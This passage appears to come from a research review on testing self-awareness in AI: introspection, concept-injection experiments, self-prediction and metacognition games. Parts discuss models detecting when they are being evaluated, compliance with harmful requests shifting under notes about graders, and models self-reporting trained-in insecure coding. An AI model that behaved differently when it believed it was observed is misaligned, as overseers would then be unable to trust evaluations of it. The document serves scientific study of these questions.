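| Social | Information about how others see it | Let one observer see it fail, then ask which observers will check its work | Ask about another system that failed |
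| Temporal | Use of its own history and anticipation of changes to itself | Change its record, or describe an update it will undergo | Use another system's record or update |
| Metacognitive | Information about its current internal states | Ask it to report or act on a state | Give an outside observer the same visible evidence |

### Its own body and outputs

The bodily dimension can apply literally to robots. Meertens and colleagues define minimal self-awareness in robots as monitoring and responding to one's own physical states. They mention a soft robot that combines several kinds of sensor to work out its position when it cannot see itself. A robot can also detect a fault by comparing the movement it expects with the one it makes. As with the dog wearing a wide pack, good evidence would be a robot that changes its plan after damage but before its first collision.

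Task performance is a poor measure of an AI system's self-awareness. Meertens and colleagues describe a warehouse experiment in which a robot swarm had either rough or exact information about where boxes were, and could either only detect faults or also diagnose them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient. Engineers may therefore have good reason to give a robot less information about itself.

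For a language model without a robot body, the nearest equivalent is telling its own words from someone else's. Rudolf Laine and colleagues tested this in their 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset, an early collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one task, a model must pick which of two texts it probably wrote. Later results conflict. Some researchers have found that models recognise their own writing more often than chance would predict, but a 2025 test of ten models found that they rarely did. Success might show only that a model finds its own style familiar, much as Horowitz's dogs may have found their own urine familiar.

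In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a more direct test on Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He planted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 said it was an accident. But when he added a pattern representing bread to the model's internal activity before the planted word, it accepted the word as intended. So its answer depended on earlier activity inside the model, not just on the visible text. But the added pattern might only have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation. Also asking the model whether the word fits could separate these explanations.

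### How others see it

Language models do well on puzzles about other minds. In Li and colleagues' study, the median model scored higher than all three human groups on social awareness. In one puzzle, the model has to work out where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks a turnip is. But the model is not a character in the story, so the puzzle doesn't test whether it represents itself in relation to others.

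A model that can tell when people are testing it comes closer to social self-awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 openly available models to sort chat transcripts into tests and ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in earlier research.

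Much of this success came from the format. Test questions often look like exam questions, so the researchers used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately. On these prompts, the score of one of the better models fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the best score was 0.622. The transcripts also came from other conversations, so a model could sort them correctly without applying the distinction to its own conversation.

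In another experiment, 35 models received harmful requests, some with an added note. Average compliance was 18.0 per cent without a note, 13.2 per cent when the note said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said instead that the situation was real. Since both notes reduced compliance, the models may have been responding to anything that made the request sound serious, rather than to being watched.

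A better test would vary what observers know about the agent. Suppose the agent makes an arithmetic error that one colleague sees and another does not. If the agent expects only the first colleague to double-check its next calculation, it is taking its own reputation into account. Researchers should keep the colleagues' tone the same, because a difference could reveal who saw the error.

### Its own past and future

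Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a version of the model Qwen could detect a change to its internal activity. During a conversation, they added a pattern representing a concept to that activity, and later asked the model whether anyone had done so. Its detection rate was 0.3 per cent, but rose to 39.9 per cent after it read a document arguing that introspection is possible for AI. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

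The model's answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had added, 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 bits without it. Perfect identification would take log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if all nine concepts were equally common. The model may have detected a trace that was still present, as a pigeon might still feel the effect of pecking, without representing an event in its past. The rise in detection also shows that asking in only one way can badly underestimate a model's abilities.

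Models can sometimes report habits they acquired in training. In *Tell me about yourself: LLMs are aware of their learned behaviors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave models extra training, known as *fine-tuning*, on examples of a particular behaviour. Models trained to write insecure code could output "The code I write is insecure". This is more informative than a general claim to be honest or helpful, because the habit was new. But a model could learn the description along with the habit, without inspecting itself. Researchers need to ask whether a second model could report the habit equally well after training on the same examples, presented as the first model's behaviour.

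A written record of a system's behaviour can help any reader predict that behaviour, not only the system itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 model versions behaved in nine evaluations. In one, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each of many school and university subjects. They then asked the models to predict such rates. When a model was given its measured behaviour on other parts of an evaluation, its predictions correlated 0.19 with its actual rates. Predictions by a separate model given the same record correlated 0.28 with those rates.

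Another problem is that fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. If a model abandons 40 per cent of its correct answers, developers can train it to predict that rate. But if the training lowers the actual rate to 25 per cent, the prediction of 40 per cent is out of date. Blandfort and Pawar found this kind of mismatch after fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour.

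Researchers could test whether a model can anticipate changes to itself. They could show it the examples they intend to train it on, record its predictions about how it will change, and then train a copy. A second model should predict the same changes from the same information, and the researchers should then repeat the test with the roles swapped. If each model predicts its own changes better than the other model does, general knowledge about training is unlikely to explain the difference.

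### What an outside observer could not know

A friend can see you yawn and conclude that you are tired, but you can know it without watching yourself. Philosophers call this way of knowing one's own states *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that it matters for language models because a correct self-report may come from evidence that anyone could use.

Researchers reported that a model could tell its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) later found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. The models seemed to rely on how adventurous the text sounded.

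*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a stronger outside observer, a second model trained on the first one's actual behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the first model to predict properties of its own answers to new questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Llama 70B predicted itself about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions tended to follow the change. The method did not work on more complex tasks.

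The model may have predicted its answer by partly working it out, much as a person can predict which dessert they will choose by imagining the menu. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a discussion of the results, one of the researchers accepts this "self-simulation" as a possible mechanism. Self-simulation would give a model an advantage over outsiders in predicting its answers, but it would not require the model to represent its own state.

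Similarity between models can also be mistaken for introspection. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its general guesses about an answer will tend to match its own behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* controls for this by measuring how similar two models' internal predictions are. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports in that study.

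More recent results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and found that each model could learn to predict the other just as well. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found, without any fine-tuning, that models estimated their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. The last two results are evidence that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. But the other models in *Me, Myself, and π* had no training on the model they were predicting, so that model's advantage might be explained by its being more similar to itself than they were.

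Blandfort and Pawar's results are more discouraging, and they cover newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Yet predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated better with a model's behaviour (0.28), as did the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

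In most of these evaluations, the models differed enough from one another that each had something specific to know about itself. In some, an estimated 97 per cent of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to a model. The models apparently understood reasonably well how AI assistants behave in general but knew little about how they themselves differed. They also favoured themselves, predicting less harmful behaviour than they did for a generic agent.

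Blandfort and Pawar suggest how their findings could fit with Binder's. A model can predict a property of a single answer by starting to compute that answer, but it doesn't compute in any one conversation how often it gives in across hundreds of them. Similarly, you can tell that you are annoyed now without knowing how often you get annoyed in meetings.

### Injected concepts

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey created the state that the model had to report. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it prepared to answer a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that roughly represented dust. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything.

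A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order kept the model from inferring the concept from its own output. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials under the best settings. When no thought was injected, none of the Claude models in public use reported one in 100 trials.

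The injection might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no rise in yes answers. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then talk about dust without claiming an injection, but it still detected concepts in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

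*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offered another explanation, that models notice something unusual without specifically detecting a change to their internal states. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen models that seemed to pass Lindsey's test often reported injections in these trials. Even when the researchers added an option for reporting a change to the prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish prompt changes from injections.

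They could not test Claude this way because outsiders lack access to its internal activity. Confusion about the source does not rule out introspection, since you can notice a tune in your head without knowing whether you heard it on the radio. But a model that detects only that something is unusual could be using a simple alarm. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity exceeds a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but the system would not represent that state as its own.

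A simple alarm would not explain how a model *names* the concept, but an injected pattern for dust could directly make the word "dust" more likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore measures detection and naming separately, testing Gemma 3 on 500 concepts. Properties of the injected patterns explained 44 per cent of the variation in detection. This variation might help researchers tell whether the model is monitoring its thoughts or just reacting to certain kinds of disturbance.

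### Acting on uncertainty

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out tests used with animals. In its Delegate Game, a model is shown how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many correct answers as possible, and the model never has to report its confidence.

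If a model monitors its own knowledge, it should pass on questions that it would get wrong. Ackerman identified these questions with an earlier test. He also controlled for clues that anyone could see, such as topic, length and how hard people found the question. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between passing and being wrong on the earlier test was never above 0.3. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 with a more sensitive measure, based on how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers.

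Some models hardly ever delegated, even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. Like the capuchins that took tests they could have declined, these models might have had the information but not used it. Nearly all models delegated more to better teammates, which shows some grasp of a teammate's ability but not of how the teammate sees them. Carruthers's objection to the animal research also applies, since a model could delegate a question because it predicts a wrong answer, without representing its own ignorance.

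In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question again without its first answer and is told that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it must work out what it said and choose something else. Models often change their answers when a prompt changes, so Ackerman compared this with a version saying that the answer had been "lost in transmission". Some models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and none of his alternative explanations accounted for this in GPT models. The models that did well here were not the same as those that did well at delegating, which suggests that predicting one's own answer is a separate ability from judging whether one knows the answer.

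### Profiles for artificial systems

Meertens and colleagues propose *awareness profiles* with five provisional dimensions: spatial, temporal, metacognitive, agentive and self-awareness. They limit self-awareness to the system's physical states, so most of the abilities that matter for a chatbot fall under the other dimensions. Researchers would choose abilities for each dimension and test each ability with several tasks suited to the system. They would measure how reliably the system succeeds and whether it copes with disruption and new conditions. Their example profiles, for a delivery swarm, a farm robot and a medical image classifier, are hypothetical.

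Li and colleagues score 18 models on 15 abilities in four groups: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. But they also average the groups into a single total, which loses information. Some of the measures are doubtful too. To test whether a model has a stable self-image, they ask it each question ten times, such as what its favourite ice-cream flavour is, and add up the squared proportions of the different answers. Seven answers of vanilla and three of chocolate score 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while ten of vanilla score 1. Setting a model's temperature to zero would make its answers almost identical and so raise its score without giving it a self-image.

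Their comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The lowest-scoring human group scored about 50 per cent higher than the median model on self-awareness. But the researchers left out two of the four self-awareness abilities because the tests did not suit people. They set the human score for a third, recognising one's own writing, at 100 per cent after a pilot test. The human groups' scores could therefore differ only on the fourth, judging what one knows.

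With the scale and evidence grades used for animals, Lindsey's results give a modest profile of Claude Opus 4.1 within a single conversation.

| Dimension | Score and evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | 2, suggestive | Its answer about a planted word depended on its earlier internal activity |
| Social | ?, none | These experiments did not test how it represents others' views of it |
| Temporal | ?, insufficient | The planted-word result also involves its past, but is too narrow to count twice |
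| Metacognitive | 2, suggestive | It reported and named some injected concepts, but may have detected only that something was unusual |

The profile would not automatically apply to an agent built on the same weights, or to a later model. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also matters. None of the models that Lindsey tested before post-training detected injections more often than it gave false alarms, and models with the same initial training but different post-training performed differently.

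The top score of 3, for representing a fact as being about oneself, needs care because a language model can easily produce words like "I don't remember". A score of 3 would require the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for, showing that a separate internal process represents the state and produces the report.

### Do the dimensions rise together across models?

Almost any two abilities are likely to be correlated across language models, because stronger models do better on most tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which the average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Correlated scores on self-awareness tests would therefore not be enough to establish a general factor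 in self-awareness.

The usual method is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two scores are related among models of equal general capability. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two self-awareness scores, and *r*₁c and *r*₂c are their correlations with capability, it is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁c *r*₂c) / √[(1 − *r*₁c²)(1 − *r*₂c²)]

If the two scores correlate 0.6 with each other and each correlates 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. With 18 models, as in Li and colleagues' study, the 95 per cent interval would run from roughly −0.30 to 0.63. Even this interval would be too narrow, because some of those models are versions of one another and, like closely related species, are not independent.

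Some tests also reward capability directly. Li and colleagues count a model as knowing the limits of its knowledge when it solves a problem and reports that it can, or fails and reports that it cannot. A model that always reported that it could would score 80 per cent if it answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly and 50 per cent if it answered half correctly, without monitoring its own knowledge in either case.

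They argue that awareness is distinct from general ability, because models with similar scores on standard benchmarks can differ widely in awareness. But they do not report partial correlations between their four groups. Two abilities, keeping a stable self-image and listing the facts used to solve a problem, tended to fall as the total rose. The decline in listing facts may partly come from the scoring, which includes only problems the model solved. Stronger models solve harder problems, where the right facts may be harder to list.

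There is better evidence that abilities within a single dimension can be separate. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of evaluation awareness and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. The different patterns of success in Ackerman's two games also support this. However, unreliable tests can also produce weak correlations, and many of the models in Nayan's study scored close to chance.

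*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six kinds of information about a model's situation corresponded to nearly unrelated patterns of internal activity. This doesn't show whether the six corresponding abilities vary independently across models, because a model could store each kind of information separately even if all six abilities improved together from one model to the next.

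Unlike biologists, AI researchers could also make several copies of a model, train each copy on one dimension, and test it on the other three. As a control, another copy should get the same amount of training on something unrelated to itself. If training a model to judge its own knowledge also helped it recognise its own outputs and predict how updates would change it, the abilities would probably share a mechanism. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict one kind of behaviour, the models did not get broadly better at predicting others, which is an early hint against a shared mechanism.
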